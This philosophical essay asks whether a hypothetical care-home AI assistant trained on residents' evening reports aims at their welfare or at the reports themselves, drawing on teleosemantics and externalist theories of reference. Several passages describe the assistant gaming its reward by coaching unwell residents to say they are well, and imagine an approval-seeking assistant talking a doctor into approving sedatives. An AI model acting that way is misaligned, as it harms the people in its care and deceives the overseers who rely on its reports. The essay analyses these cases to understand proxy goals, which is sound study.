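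On Karen Neander's theory, a perceptual state is about whatever the perceptual system was selected to respond to. No frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutritional value, so selection couldn't have favoured that sensitivity. The frog's state is therefore about something small, dark and moving, and a frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't misperceived it. Neander adds a rule to exclude retinal images. If the system responds to images as a means of responding to small, dark, moving things, and not the reverse, the state is about those things.

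Dretske gave learning the central role in determining what a state represents. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird already has a visual state that correlates with red pellets. Because pecking is rewarded when this state is active, learning connects the state to pecking, and the state acquires the function of indicating red pellets. On this view, the state that triggers a frog's snapping has no content of this kind, because the snapping is innate.

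A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski comes closer to the care home. Creatures called kimu have only one enemy, the snorf, which hunt in a valley at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state triggered by red, and an urge to approach red things. These kimu climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, so the snorf don't catch them and the mutation spreads. Red is a proxy for safety from snorf, which is what selection favoured. Neander's theory implies that the brain state is about red. Millikan accepts that on her theory it represents something like "fewer snorf this way", even though a kimu might not recognise a snorf standing in front of it. Pietroski found this hard to believe, because a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag.

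Papineau replies that intuitions about the case depend on how much machinery we imagine the kimu having. If they had general-purpose vision that also helped them find apples, their state could be about red. If the state does nothing except keep them away from snorf, it seems more natural to read it as being about snorf. So on some versions of teleosemantics, a state can be about a target the creature cannot detect. The kimu's state can be about snorf because snorf really did eat kimu that stayed in the valley.

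### The argument from reward

Training seems to give the care assistant a different kind of history. On Millikan's theory, the part of the network that chooses plans is the receiver of S, and training strengthened it on evenings when the log showed a 1. On one in ten of these evenings the resident said yes only to be polite, but the reward was the same because it depended on the yes.

The other accounts seem to agree. Papineau's earlier work holds that a desire produced by individual learning is about the conditions that constituted a reward, and a recorded yes is what constituted the reward here. On Dretske's account, learning recruited S because S correlated with something that paid off, and reports paid off whether or not they were true. By Neander's rule, S would be about welfare only if training had favoured responding to reports as a means of responding to welfare. All of this rests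 on one argument:

1. Training changes the network only in response to the recorded reward and to what the network received and did.
2. Once we hold those fixed, the resident's welfare makes no further difference to the change.
3. What a state has the function of doing depends on what made a difference to such changes.
4. So training selected the assistant for raising reports and not for raising welfare.

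We can write the second premise as an equation. Let Δ be the change in the network's parameters after one evening, *h* everything the network received and did, and *r* the recorded reward. Then

Pr(Δ | *h*, *r*, W) = Pr(Δ | *h*, *r*).

In statisticians' terms, the reward *screens off* welfare from the change.

For the frog's ancestors, by contrast, the difference between flies and pellets could affect survival even when the two looked the same. If two frogs receive the same retinal image and snap in the same way, but one swallows a fly and the other a pellet, only the first has been fed. The fly's food value itself helped keep frogs alive, and the image didn't screen off that effect.

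The second premise is true of this assistant. But the comparison with evolution isn't quite fair, because we held the reward fixed for the assistant and only the image and the snap fixed for the frog. If we also hold fixed how many offspring each frog leaves, food value makes no further difference to the next generation's genes. Reproduction screens off food just as the reward screens off welfare. If screening off were enough to rule out a function, no part of a frog would have the function of catching food. The argument also rules out reports, since they make no difference once we know the log entry.

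The better contrast is in what can substitute for the target. A pellet can look like a fly to a frog but can't nourish it, whereas a polite yes earns an assistant the same reward as a sincere one. Training therefore *could* favour an assistant that increases reports of help without helping anyone. Whether it did depends on what the assistant was able to do during training.

Suppose that the assistant could influence reports only by making residents better or worse off. Many reinforcement learning algorithms move the parameters, on average, in the direction that increases expected reward most steeply. With *w* as the probability that a resident is well, the expected reward is 0.1 + 0.8*w*, and its gradient is

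∇(0.1 + 0.8*w*) = 0.8 ∇*w*.

So on average, training on reports changes the network in exactly the same direction as training on welfare would, but 80% as strongly. The polite lies add noise, which tends to cancel out over many evenings. Every lasting improvement in the reward happened because residents were better off. Training therefore seems to have selected the assistant for raising welfare as well as for raising reports, since the assistant raised reports by raising welfare.

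Such cases are common in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a population of antelopes in which a new form of haemoglobin improved oxygen uptake. This let the animals graze on higher ground, which improved their nutrition and health. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. A theory of content needs a rule for choosing among them, and the rules above give different answers for the care assistant. If we extend Neander's rule from perception to goals, the end takes priority over the means, and the end is the reward. Papineau's specific functions favour earlier effects over later ones. Walks, visits and calls to the staff have different immediate results, and residents' wellbeing is arguably the first effect they share. If a contented resident then grumbled to the software, the planner would not be at fault. But Papineau's rule is the one that made the frog's state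 about insects instead of nutrients, and philosophers still dispute whether it settles such cases.

The picture changes if the assistant discovers coaching while it is still in training. Compare two ways it might behave:

| | Residents who are well | Residents who report being well |
|---|---|---|
| Helps residents | 70% | 66% |
| Coaches unwell residents to say yes | 50% | 75% |

The second row assumes that 90% of well residents and 60% of unwell residents say yes. Training now favours coaching, even though coaching leaves more residents unwell. Once the training history includes gains like this, only "raising reports", and not "raising welfare", describes everything that training favoured. The case that the system's goal is about the proxy is therefore much stronger if the system found such shortcuts in training than if it never did.

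### Selection by people

People shape an AI system along with reward, since they decide which reward to use, which models to keep and what to use them for, and they often care about the target. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, use externalism to explain how people and AI systems could understand each other, and an externalist can say that facts about people help determine what S is about. The relevant purpose might come from the designers' intentions, from the system's own "survival" when people choose which models to keep, or from the larger system that humans and the AI form together.

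The designers rewarded reports only because reports indicate welfare. In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski describes a chain in which evolution optimised a human, the human optimised an algorithm, and the algorithm optimised a language model. If purposes pass down such a chain, S might inherit the designers' purpose of tracking welfare.

But a thing doesn't always inherit the purpose of what produced it. Evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet foods tended to nourish them, but someone who wants something sweet and drinks a diet soda still gets what they wanted. The designers wrote the care home's evening question to indicate welfare, so that is its function, and the question fails at it if residents lie. It doesn't follow that S, which training produced using the question, has the same function.

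The system's "survival" can be linked more directly to the target. Suppose the company trains sixteen versions of the assistant, including the two in the table. It tries each in a different home and has nurses examine the residents before deciding which version to keep. The version that coaches residents earns more reward, but the nurses prefer the one that helps them. Welfare now affects which network survives even when we hold the reports fixed, much as food affected which frogs survived. This second selection process weakens the argument from reward.

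Selection among versions is also very coarse. Choosing one version out of sixteen provides at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information, while a year of evening reports from 1,000 residents provides up to 365,000. And if all sixteen versions contain the same state S, choosing among them doesn't select for anything S does. S would acquire the function of tracking welfare only if tracking welfare affected which version was chosen, for example because versions with a poorer S made residents worse off. Developers also rarely judge benefit by anything like a nurse's examination. If they look at renewed contracts or satisfaction surveys, these become a new proxy that might screen off welfare.

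Still, several small rounds of selection could matter. Some philosophers of biology hold that recent selection determines a trait's present function. On this view, a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. If developers repeatedly replaced assistants whose residents did badly, the function of the surviving states could shift towards welfare, whatever reward the original training used.

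*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* drops training history altogether. It proposes that an AI system has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has that function even if its training consisted of predicting the next word. One objection, from Hurshman, is that engineers have no idea what the parts of a neural network do, so they can't intend the parts to do anything. The paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but the minerals still had the function of forming them, because that was how the minerals contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

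This explains how the care assistant as a whole could have the function of promoting welfare. It is less clear that this makes S *about* welfare. The minerals' function was to form plates, whereas the concrete's function was to resist seawater. Similarly, S might contribute to residents' welfare by tracking their reports, in which case its own function would be to track reports. So the distality problem recurs for the system's parts.

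Deployment functions also make content depend on who is using the network. If a marketing firm ran an identical copy to improve satisfaction scores, S would no longer count as being about welfare in that copy, though nothing inside the network had changed. Defenders might accept this. The paper argues that researchers study the inside of models mainly to find out how the models serve, or fail to serve, people's current purposes, which may differ from what training stabilised. That is a good reason to describe a part as failing its users, but a weaker reason to think that the part's content guides what the network will do next, since the copies in the two firms would do the same things.

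The remaining candidate is the combined system of humans and AI. In the care home, this would include staff who notice when a resident looks ill and override the assistant's plans. The staff can respond to welfare even where the assistant can't, so the combined system's purpose could be about welfare. But then that goal may belong to the care home, with S acting as its detector of reports.

### When training produces a goal

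The argument so far assumes that the assistant has a goal. Butlin asks which kinds of training can give a system goals. He compares supervised learning, in which a system receives the correct answer after each output, with reinforcement learning, in which it receives only a reward and a new situation.

AlexNet is an image classifier from 2012, trained by supervised learning. It satisfies Dretske's conditions for agency because it has internal states that correlate with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" when those states are active. Butlin thinks this shows that Dretske's conditions are too weak. AlexNet has the function of classifying images, but it doesn't pursue anything, just as a heart has a function without being an agent. Its answers had no effect on which image came next, so it never learned to give one answer in order to make a better one possible later.

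Reinforcement learning systems do learn this. One common method keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward that follows from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the algorithm adjusts the estimate in the direction of

*r* + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*),

where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose that physiotherapy on Monday leaves a resident sore, so he complains that evening, but he goes for a walk on Tuesday and reports being well. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment covers half the error. After the first Tuesday, the estimate for the walk rises from 0 to 0.5. The following Monday, the error for physiotherapy is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so its estimate rises to about 0.23 even though it has never earned any reward on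 the day itself. The assistant comes to choose physiotherapy for what it leads to.

Butlin calls such behaviour *instrumental*, and holds that a system is an agent if and only if its outputs result from learning that is sensitive to this kind of value. An assistant that learned which activity gets the best report on a single evening, when the choice has no effect on later evenings, wouldn't normally count as an agent. Neither would a network trained by supervised learning to copy a good assistant's decisions, even if it always behaved exactly as that assistant does. A network that developers have frozen after reinforcement learning would still count, because its outputs result from the right kind of learning.

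Butlin explains an agent's actions by their contribution to greater reward over an episode, and every number in the calculation above comes from the log. So his account gives the care assistant a goal, but the goal seems to be about reward rather than the target. He uses "goal" to mean a standard of success that comes from a system's history, not what a person has in mind when pursuing a goal. His view is therefore compatible with Turner's point that reward strengthens computations without making a system value reward, because an agent could meet or miss Butlin's standard while its internal states represented something else.

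### Fine-tuning and human beliefs

Language models go through two kinds of training. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Developers then *fine-tune* it, often by having people rank its answers and using reinforcement learning to make highly ranked answers more likely. Butlin doesn't count a model that has only been pre-trained as an agent, because its predictions in training never affected its later inputs. This doesn't settle whether the model's states can be about the world.

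Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a language model's internal states can refer to things in the world. They require that a state carry information about something in the world and that selection have given it the function of carrying that information. Text carries information about the world because people living in it wrote the text. This information is indirect, as is most people's knowledge of enriched uranium. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also finds nothing unusual in the indirect connection, and considers it harder to settle whether a model has any function directed at particular things in the world.

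Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning can supply that function. Success at predicting the next word depends only on language. But when people rank answers for truthfulness, they say, success depends on how the world is, so the model acquires the function of producing true statements. An answer that doesn't match the facts is then a misrepresentation. By the same standard, an early model that learned only to match pictures with captions wasn't about the world, even though its training included pictures, because nothing in that training checked its outputs against the world.

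*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also uses teleosemantics but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's judgements of the model's answers. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly objects that language models get their connection to the world from human raters. He argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that had to find food and escape danger, and that it is no longer convincing when selection is for adequate language.

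The argument from reward also applies when truth is the target and a rater's belief is the proxy. If most raters believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model loses reward for saying "Canberra". The argument is stronger here than in the care home, where polite lies were random and cancelled out over many evenings. Raters' misconceptions are often shared and predictable, so a model can gain reward by learning them. Where raters are nearly always right, or their mistakes follow no pattern, rewarding belief trains the model in much the same direction as rewarding truth would, and the case for belief as the learned goal is weaker.

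Fine-tuning doesn't always depend on anyone's beliefs, though. The reward can come from running a program to see whether it works. In a 2026 article about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots whose training combines images, language and movement, so that some of the robots' states persist because those states help them change the world in a certain way. A care assistant whose reward came from residents' blood tests would be closer to these robots than to a chatbot, although blood tests measure health rather than welfare.

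The two authors also raise the possibility that a model's contents match no human concept. S might be about some mixture of calm, sociable and compliant evenings that nobody has needed a word for. Most of the debate about welfare and reports leaves out this possibility, and a theory based on training history gives no reason to exclude it.

Even if S turned out to be about what residents say or believe, the assistant could still be competent. According to the conference paper, a system can have abilities that matter in the world, and even understanding, without having states directed at the world.

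### Swampman

If content depends on history, two things that are now exactly alike can differ in what their states are about. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that particles collide by chance and form a perfect physical duplicate of him, known as *Swampman*, who talks like him and whom his family can't tell from him. But Swampman has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything, so etiological theories imply that nothing in his brain has a function and none of his thoughts are about anything, which many people find hard to accept.

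An ordinary copy of a neural network isn't a Swampman, because it descends from the original. A less far-fetched case is a bigger problem for historical theories. Suppose residents are perfectly candid throughout training, so their reports always match their welfare. One company trains an assistant on the reports, and another trains one on readings from an instrument that measures welfare directly. Both companies start with the same parameters and make the same random choices. The two networks receive exactly the same numbers, so they end up identical. If the argument from reward is right, one network has a goal about reports and the other has a goal about welfare. An engineer could find out which is which only from the training records, not by testing or inspecting the networks.

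This may not be as strange as it sounds, since two indistinguishable photographs can show different twins, depending on who stood in front of the camera. Millikan and Neander defend the verdict that Swampman has no thoughts by comparing content to water. Before anyone knew chemistry, people could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but they were wrong to think it possible. Similarly, we can imagine Swampman having thoughts, but if content is by nature historical, he has none. Papineau claims only that teleosemantics describes what content is in the actual world, so a being that exists only in a thought experiment can't refute it. That reply doesn't cover the two assistants, because engineers could nearly build them.

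Other philosophers still appeal to functions but make them depend much less on history. On Bence Nanay's theory, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. For an AI system, the nearest thing to fitness is perhaps its chance of staying in use. S would then have the function of indicating welfare if doing so would help the assistant stay in use, which depends on whether the people who run the home could tell.

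Demski responds by separating two senses of "optimised". Something is *historically optimised* if an optimisation process actually produced it. It is *structurally optimised* if supposing that it had been optimised for some purpose predicts its features well, as supposing that a grandmaster wants to win predicts their moves. Swampman's thoughts are optimised only in the structural sense. Accepting that sense implies that if drifting gas happened to form "1+1=2", the pattern would mean something. Demski sees this as a choice between two reasonable notions rather than a dilemma for the theory. He adds that even on the historical reading, Swampman's thoughts would soon acquire content, because his brain would start correcting them as he looked around. A network with frozen parameters might not be able to acquire content this way.

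The structural reading treats the two assistants alike, as many people would want, but it doesn't determine what their shared goal is about. The descriptions "optimised for welfare" and "optimised for reports" predict every feature of the two networks equally well, because the same training could have served either purpose.

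## Reference through description, language and deference

The theories so far have tried to connect S to welfare through what S responds to, or through what training shaped it to do. But people often refer to things without any such connection of their own. A patient can ask a doctor about a disease whose symptoms she couldn't recognise, and her question is still about that disease. If AI systems can do the same, an assistant that can't tell a polite yes from a sincere one might still have a goal about welfare, because it acquired the concept from people who have it.

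### Referring to things one cannot recognise

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. The two liquids look and taste the same. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water" and couldn't have told the liquids apart. But *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) explains that people on Earth can truly say there is no water on Twin Earth. Their word refers to H₂O because that is the liquid they have always used it for. So two speakers can be alike in everything they believe and can detect, and still refer to different things.

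Putnam's example of elms and beeches is closer to the care home than Twin Earth is. Welfare and reports are both present in the care home, whereas there is no XYZ on Earth for "water" to refer to. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, although both trees may grow in their town. If one of these people points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they have said something false, so their word "beech" refers to beeches, not elms. Putnam's explanation is partly that they defer to experts, using "beech" for whatever trees the experts would call beeches.

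Saul Kripke argued that a speaker can refer to someone even when everything they believe about that person is false. In Mandelkern and Linzen's version, Luke knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from reading a single sentence, which states that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. The only description he could give of Peano fits Gödel, but his use of the name goes back to Peano through the sentence's writer and many others.

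In 1979 Tyler Burge extended this kind of argument from words to thoughts. He imagined a patient who has had arthritis for years and comes to fear that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis affects only joints. The patient accepts the correction and asks what is wrong with his thigh. He had been wrong about arthritis, so his fear must have been about arthritis all along. Burge then imagined the same man in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for some ailments of the thigh. There his fear would have been about that wider condition, though nothing inside him would be different.

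Burge's case matters most for goals, because the patient's wish to be rid of arthritis depends on the community just as his fear does. The wish also depends on his readiness to be corrected. If he had replied that by "arthritis" he meant only the pain in his leg, it would be much less plausible that he had been thinking about the disease doctors call arthritis.

In each of these cases somebody else, such as a botanist, a doctor or someone who knew Peano, has a better connection to the referent. Kripke also allowed a speaker to fix a name's referent with a description. An astronomer could have named Neptune before anyone saw it, by using the name for whatever planet was disturbing the orbit of Uranus.

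### The sealed envelope

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a description to show how a machine could have a goal without knowing what the goal requires. In his example, which Petersen discusses, an agent has the goal of realising the values described in a letter inside a sealed envelope. The agent can describe its target but can't yet identify it, though it can learn about the person who wrote the letter and guess what they would have written. On Bostrom's view, this learning changes the agent's beliefs about its goal but not the goal itself.

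Until it knows more, such an agent can weigh its guesses. Suppose the care assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the letter asks for residents to be well, and a 30% chance that it asks for them to report being well. It scores each plan by the percentage of residents who would meet the request. With the figures from the earlier comparison, helping leaves 70% of residents well and 66% reporting it, while coaching leaves 50% well and 75% reporting it. The expected scores are

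helping: 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 66 = 68.8

coaching: 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 75 = 57.5.

The assistant therefore helps, and would start coaching only if its confidence that the letter is about welfare fell below 31%. Petersen adds that such an agent would have little incentive to harm people while it was still guessing, since harming them would probably go against the letter's instructions, whatever they are.

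However, the description has to keep referring to the same thing when circumstances change. "The values in the envelope" could mean the values the designers wrote down, or it could mean whatever is written on the paper inside at the time. On the second reading, the agent could replace the letter with one whose values are easier to satisfy. Similarly, designers might describe welfare to the care assistant as "whatever mainly causes residents to say yes". That description fits welfare today, but if the assistant coached enough residents, it would fit coaching. Kripke's account of names avoids this problem, because a name keeps referring to the same thing when people imagine, or bring about, different circumstances. The designers' description would need to work in the same way, by picking out the condition that *actually* causes residents' reports and continuing to refer to it.

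The envelope example also assumes that the agent has a goal about an envelope, a letter and some values. Something must make the agent's internal states refer to those things. Petersen acknowledges that Bostrom's approach leaves much of the difficulty in specifying a suitable criterion. A system trained on human writing might get the concepts it needs from language, if its words refer to anything.

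### The case that language models' words refer

A language model trained only on text has never seen a beech or met a care-home resident. A sceptic could say that it receives only strings of symbols, and that no arrangement of symbols determines what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke's message about Peano with a trail of the same shape that ants happen to leave in the sand. The trail isn't about Peano. The sceptic thinks a model's output is like the trail, because the model lacks the experiences and abilities that connect people's words to the world.

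Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke lacks them too. He knows nothing true about Peano and couldn't pick him out of a crowd. Luke differs from the ants in the history of the word he uses, and a model's training text has the same kind of history. If the model belongs to the community that uses the word, it can refer to Peano as Luke does. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that models belong to it.

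They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. He gradually learns to hold ordinary written conversations. Most people would agree that he can refer to things outside the chamber, which is good evidence that reference doesn't require the senses. But Izzy has a human mind and presumably intends to communicate, so the example doesn't address the objection that models have no intentions.

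That objection comes from Kripke, who thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states and argues that their words can refer anyway. People mostly use familiar names automatically, so once someone has learned a name, it is enough that they don't intend to use it differently. Only the initial borrowing needs something more, to ensure that the new user keeps using the name as others did before. In people this is an intention, and Koch argues that training does the same job in a language model, because it fits the model to use words as its texts use them. A model's names would then refer to the same things as ours.

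Koch extends the argument to words for natural kinds, such as "gold", and to other words that people can introduce by pointing to examples, such as "money". "Welfare" may be one of these, since people learn it from examples of lives that go well or badly and apply it to further cases of the same type. Philosophers disagree, however, about whether welfare is pleasure, getting what one wants or something else. If the examples have no common nature, the word may not have a precise referent, whoever uses it, but it still doesn't refer to saying yes to a machine every evening.

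Training can change what a system's words refer to. Koch notes that developers could train a system to depart from ordinary usage, and they might do so by accident. Suppose fine-tuning rewards the care assistant for writing "the resident is well" whenever the log shows a 1. The assistant may come to write this even when the conversation clearly shows that the resident is miserable. According to the philosopher Gareth Evans, a name refers to the main source of the information its user associates with it, so its referent can change without anyone intending it to. The standard example is "Madagascar", which once named part of mainland Africa and came to name the island through a misunderstanding. If reports became the main source of the assistant's information about "being well", the phrase's referent could change in a similar way.

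### Objections from intention and history

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument relies heavily on the history of words. Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that history alone can't determine what a word refers to. It can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not XYZ, because there was never any XYZ on Earth, but not why "water" refers to H₂O and not oxygen, since every sample of water anyone has named also contained oxygen.

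Ostertag argues that appealing to experts doesn't by itself settle what "water" refers to. Chemists don't call pure oxygen "water", but they don't use the word consistently either. They apply it to impure water when they want a drink, and even in the laboratory the purity they require depends on the experiment. So something beyond the word's history has to explain which uses the rest of us defer to. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had the right intentions, which he doubts, or if reference didn't require deference.

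The distality problem also arises for words. When children learn to say that someone is well, that person is usually also smiling or saying so, so the history of the word "well" includes both welfare and these signs. People separate the two in how they later use the word. They say things like "She told me she was fine, but she wasn't", and they withdraw the word when they discover that a smile was false. Language models encounter this pattern constantly in text and can learn to follow it. A model's use of "welfare" in this way is better evidence that the word isn't about reports than the word's ancestry alone.

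Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend a stronger conclusion. They start with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else assumes she meant that. But what she said seems to be false, because she meant the animal. Hattangadi and Schoubye generalize from this case, arguing that any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, so a speaker needs attitudes that connect it with one of them. These attitudes needn't be conscious, but they must involve concepts that explain why the speaker chose those words.

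They give several reasons to think that models have no such attitudes. One is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about animals or cricket. But only the vector that enters the network is the same in both cases. Later layers combine it with information about the surrounding words, and Mandelkern and Linzen cite an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which the resulting vectors formed a separate cluster for each sense of a word. Another reason is that training only teaches models to predict pieces of text, so any beliefs they have would be about text. But training on text can produce representations of other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a model trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board.

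Hattangadi and Schoubye also have an argument that doesn't depend on how models process words. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings, and whose members happen to produce exactly the same texts as English speakers. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same parameters as one trained on English and give the same answers. They conclude that the model is sensitive only to non-semantic proxies for meaning. An externalist can accept the example and reject the conclusion, because the example is another Twin Earth case, in which two systems are internally identical but their words refer to different things. The argument is more damaging to the view that reference depends on the model's own sensitivity to meaning.

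People learn a lot from the outputs, even if the outputs are meaningless. Hattangadi and Schoubye explain that readers treat the text as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it what they call an *ersatz* meaning. This pretence often leads readers to true beliefs.

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler thinks that models' words refer, but not for Koch's reason. He argues that training uses texts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books are about. Part of his evidence is ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is weak support because such descriptions mostly repeat what people have written about language models. The comparison with counting also understates what training does, since Wheeler himself says that the trained model has implicitly internalised a semantics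 and a conception of the world, which counting "and" could not produce.

Wheeler proposes instead that a model's words refer because of what its designers intended. Suppose a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account and a bank. An automated message to "Samuel" refers to just one of them, although no employee was thinking of him, because the bank set up its system that way. Similarly, a thermostat can display a true temperature without intending anything. Designers build language models to give true answers, and when they succeed, the models' words refer *derivatively*. An accidental duplicate of the model would be a kind of Swampman, and its words wouldn't refer at all. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) also defends the modest position that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on language.

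The case that "welfare" in a model's output refers to welfare seems fairly strong, since it can rest on the word's history, the model's grasp of how people use the word, or the designers' intentions. But Koch limits his conclusion to what the words refer to, and leaves open whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. The word also refers to welfare on a poster in the care home lobby that reads "Your welfare comes first", even though the poster has no goals.

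### Grounding the states behind the words

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account is more relevant to goals because it covers a model's internal states as well as its outputs. They distinguish five things that researchers call "grounding". Four of them connect a representation to other representations, through links to the senses and movement, to other words, to what speakers have in common, or to a body of knowledge. Only the fifth, *referential* grounding, connects a representation to the thing it is about. Cojocariu argues that the problem of grounding language models remains unsolved, but agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters.

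Coelho Mollo and Millière think models can get this kind of grounding from people's writing together with fine-tuning for truthfulness. They reject two other routes that might look easier.

The first is resemblance. Models arrange their representations of colour words much as the colours themselves are arranged, with red closer to orange than to green. But you can find a matching pattern between almost any two sets of things, so a match isn't enough to make the representations about colours.

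The other is richer data. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict how the recordings continue. Its word for "apple" would be linked to the look, weight and taste of apples. Yet the model would still only be predicting recordings, just as a language model predicts text. So cameras and microphones would not be enough to make the care assistant's states about welfare, although the extra data might help it detect polite lies.

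They also suggest that a prompt can supply a standard of correctness, which lasts only as long as the prompt does. If a user lists some colour names with their correct numerical codes and asks for the code of another colour, the answer can be wrong about the colour itself.

All of this concerns statements, and goals work differently. A statement should fit the world, whereas a goal is satisfied when the world changes to fit it. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw this distinction when discussing a robot in which a language model breaks a request, such as fetching an apple, into steps. They think the standards for satisfying goals might give a model's states another kind of grounding, but they leave this for further work. So an argument that the care assistant makes meaningful statements about welfare doesn't yet show that it aims at welfare.

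### From the word to the goal

Two hypothetical care assistants, A and B, each contain a good language model. When someone asks what they are for, both write that they want residents to be well, and that being well isn't the same as saying you are. We assume that "well" refers to welfare in both answers.

They choose plans differently. Assistant A's planner uses the same internal concept that the language model uses to write about residents being well, and ranks plans by how many residents it predicts will fall under that concept. Assistant B's planner ranks plans by how often it predicts S will come on, and S responds only to reports. B also has the concept of welfare, but uses it only in conversation. A company could easily build something like B by attaching a language model to an older scheduling program.

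The home can afford either visits from a volunteer or a programme of walks. The assistants try both and learn that 75% of residents report being well after the visits and 66% after the walks. Using the earlier formula, in which 0.1 + 0.8*w* of residents say yes if a proportion *w* are well, A calculates that 81% of residents are well after the visits and 70% after the walks. Both assistants recommend the visits.

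A nurse then tells them that the volunteer has been coaching residents, and that 60% of unwell residents now say yes after a visit. Both assistants reply that the residents' answers are no longer a good guide to how they are. Well residents still say yes 90% of the time, so for A the proportion who say yes after a visit should now be

0.9*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) = 0.6 + 0.3*w*,

and because 75% of them do, only half the residents can be well.

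| | Residents who report being well | A's estimate of residents who are well, before the news | A's estimate after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer visits | 75% | 81% | 50% |
| Walks | 66% | 70% | 70% |

A switches to the walks, but B keeps recommending the visits because it still expects more residents to say yes after them. B isn't lying when it explains that the answers are unreliable. It may also predict quite accurately how many residents are well, but its planner doesn't use that prediction.

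What A has and B lacks is a connection between the concept and the choice of plans. This is similar to what Hattangadi and Schoubye require of speech, where a concept has to explain why the speaker chose certain words. For a goal, the concept has to explain why the system chose certain *actions*. An engineer could in principle check this by altering the concept inside each network. In A the recommendations would change, and in B only the conversation would. (Whether the concept's referent explains any behaviour, over and above these internal differences, is a separate question.)

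Using the concept isn't quite enough. Suppose A has mostly dealt with quiet residents and has come to treat being well as being calm, so it ranks sedatives highly. A doctor explains that a resident kept calm by a sedative may be doing badly, and that one who cries after a friend's funeral may be doing fine. Unlike the nurse's news about coaching, which was about the evidence for welfare, the doctor's correction is about what counts as welfare.

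If A revises its plans in response, it is like Burge's patient, and there is good reason to say that it was aiming at welfare all along but had misunderstood what welfare involves. If A instead agrees that doctors use the word differently but keeps recommending sedatives, its planner uses a private concept, and its goal is about calm. So a goal gets its referent from the community only if the state that drives action uses the community's concept and the system accepts correction about what falls under it.

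These conditions allow a system to aim at something it can't detect. If A received only button presses from residents, it couldn't tell polite residents from contented ones, but its goal could still be about welfare, just as someone can want to plant a beech without being able to recognise one. A version of the assistant with no language and no other source of the concept couldn't borrow its referent in this way. In practice, a correction to a system with frozen parameters may influence it only while the correction remains in its input or notes. If A returned to recommending sedatives the next morning, it would be hard to say that it had accepted the doctor's correction.

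Accepting correction can also become a goal of its own. Suppose that during training, staff gave the assistant a low reward whenever they discovered coaching. An assistant that cared only about staff approval would also abandon the visits after the nurse's message, so A's switch doesn't prove that it is aiming at welfare.

The difference is in how the system treats the expert's opinion. Someone who wants to plant a beech asks a botanist because botanists know which trees are beeches, and would gain nothing by bribing the botanist to call an elm a beech. An assistant with a goal about welfare would likewise treat the doctor's judgement as evidence that could be wrong, while one with a goal about approval would be just as satisfied if it talked the doctor into approving the sedatives.

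## Goals about unobserved variables in a world model

An assistant that treats a doctor's judgement as evidence about welfare must represent welfare separately from the judgement. It could do this with a *world model*, which assigns probabilities to states of the world, including states the assistant never observes. Welfare can then be a latent variable that the assistant infers from reports, appetites and doctors' opinions, and the assistant's goal can be about that variable instead of any of the evidence for it.

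### Choosing by an inferred quantity

For each action it could take, such an agent calculates an expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *a*) *U*(*z*),

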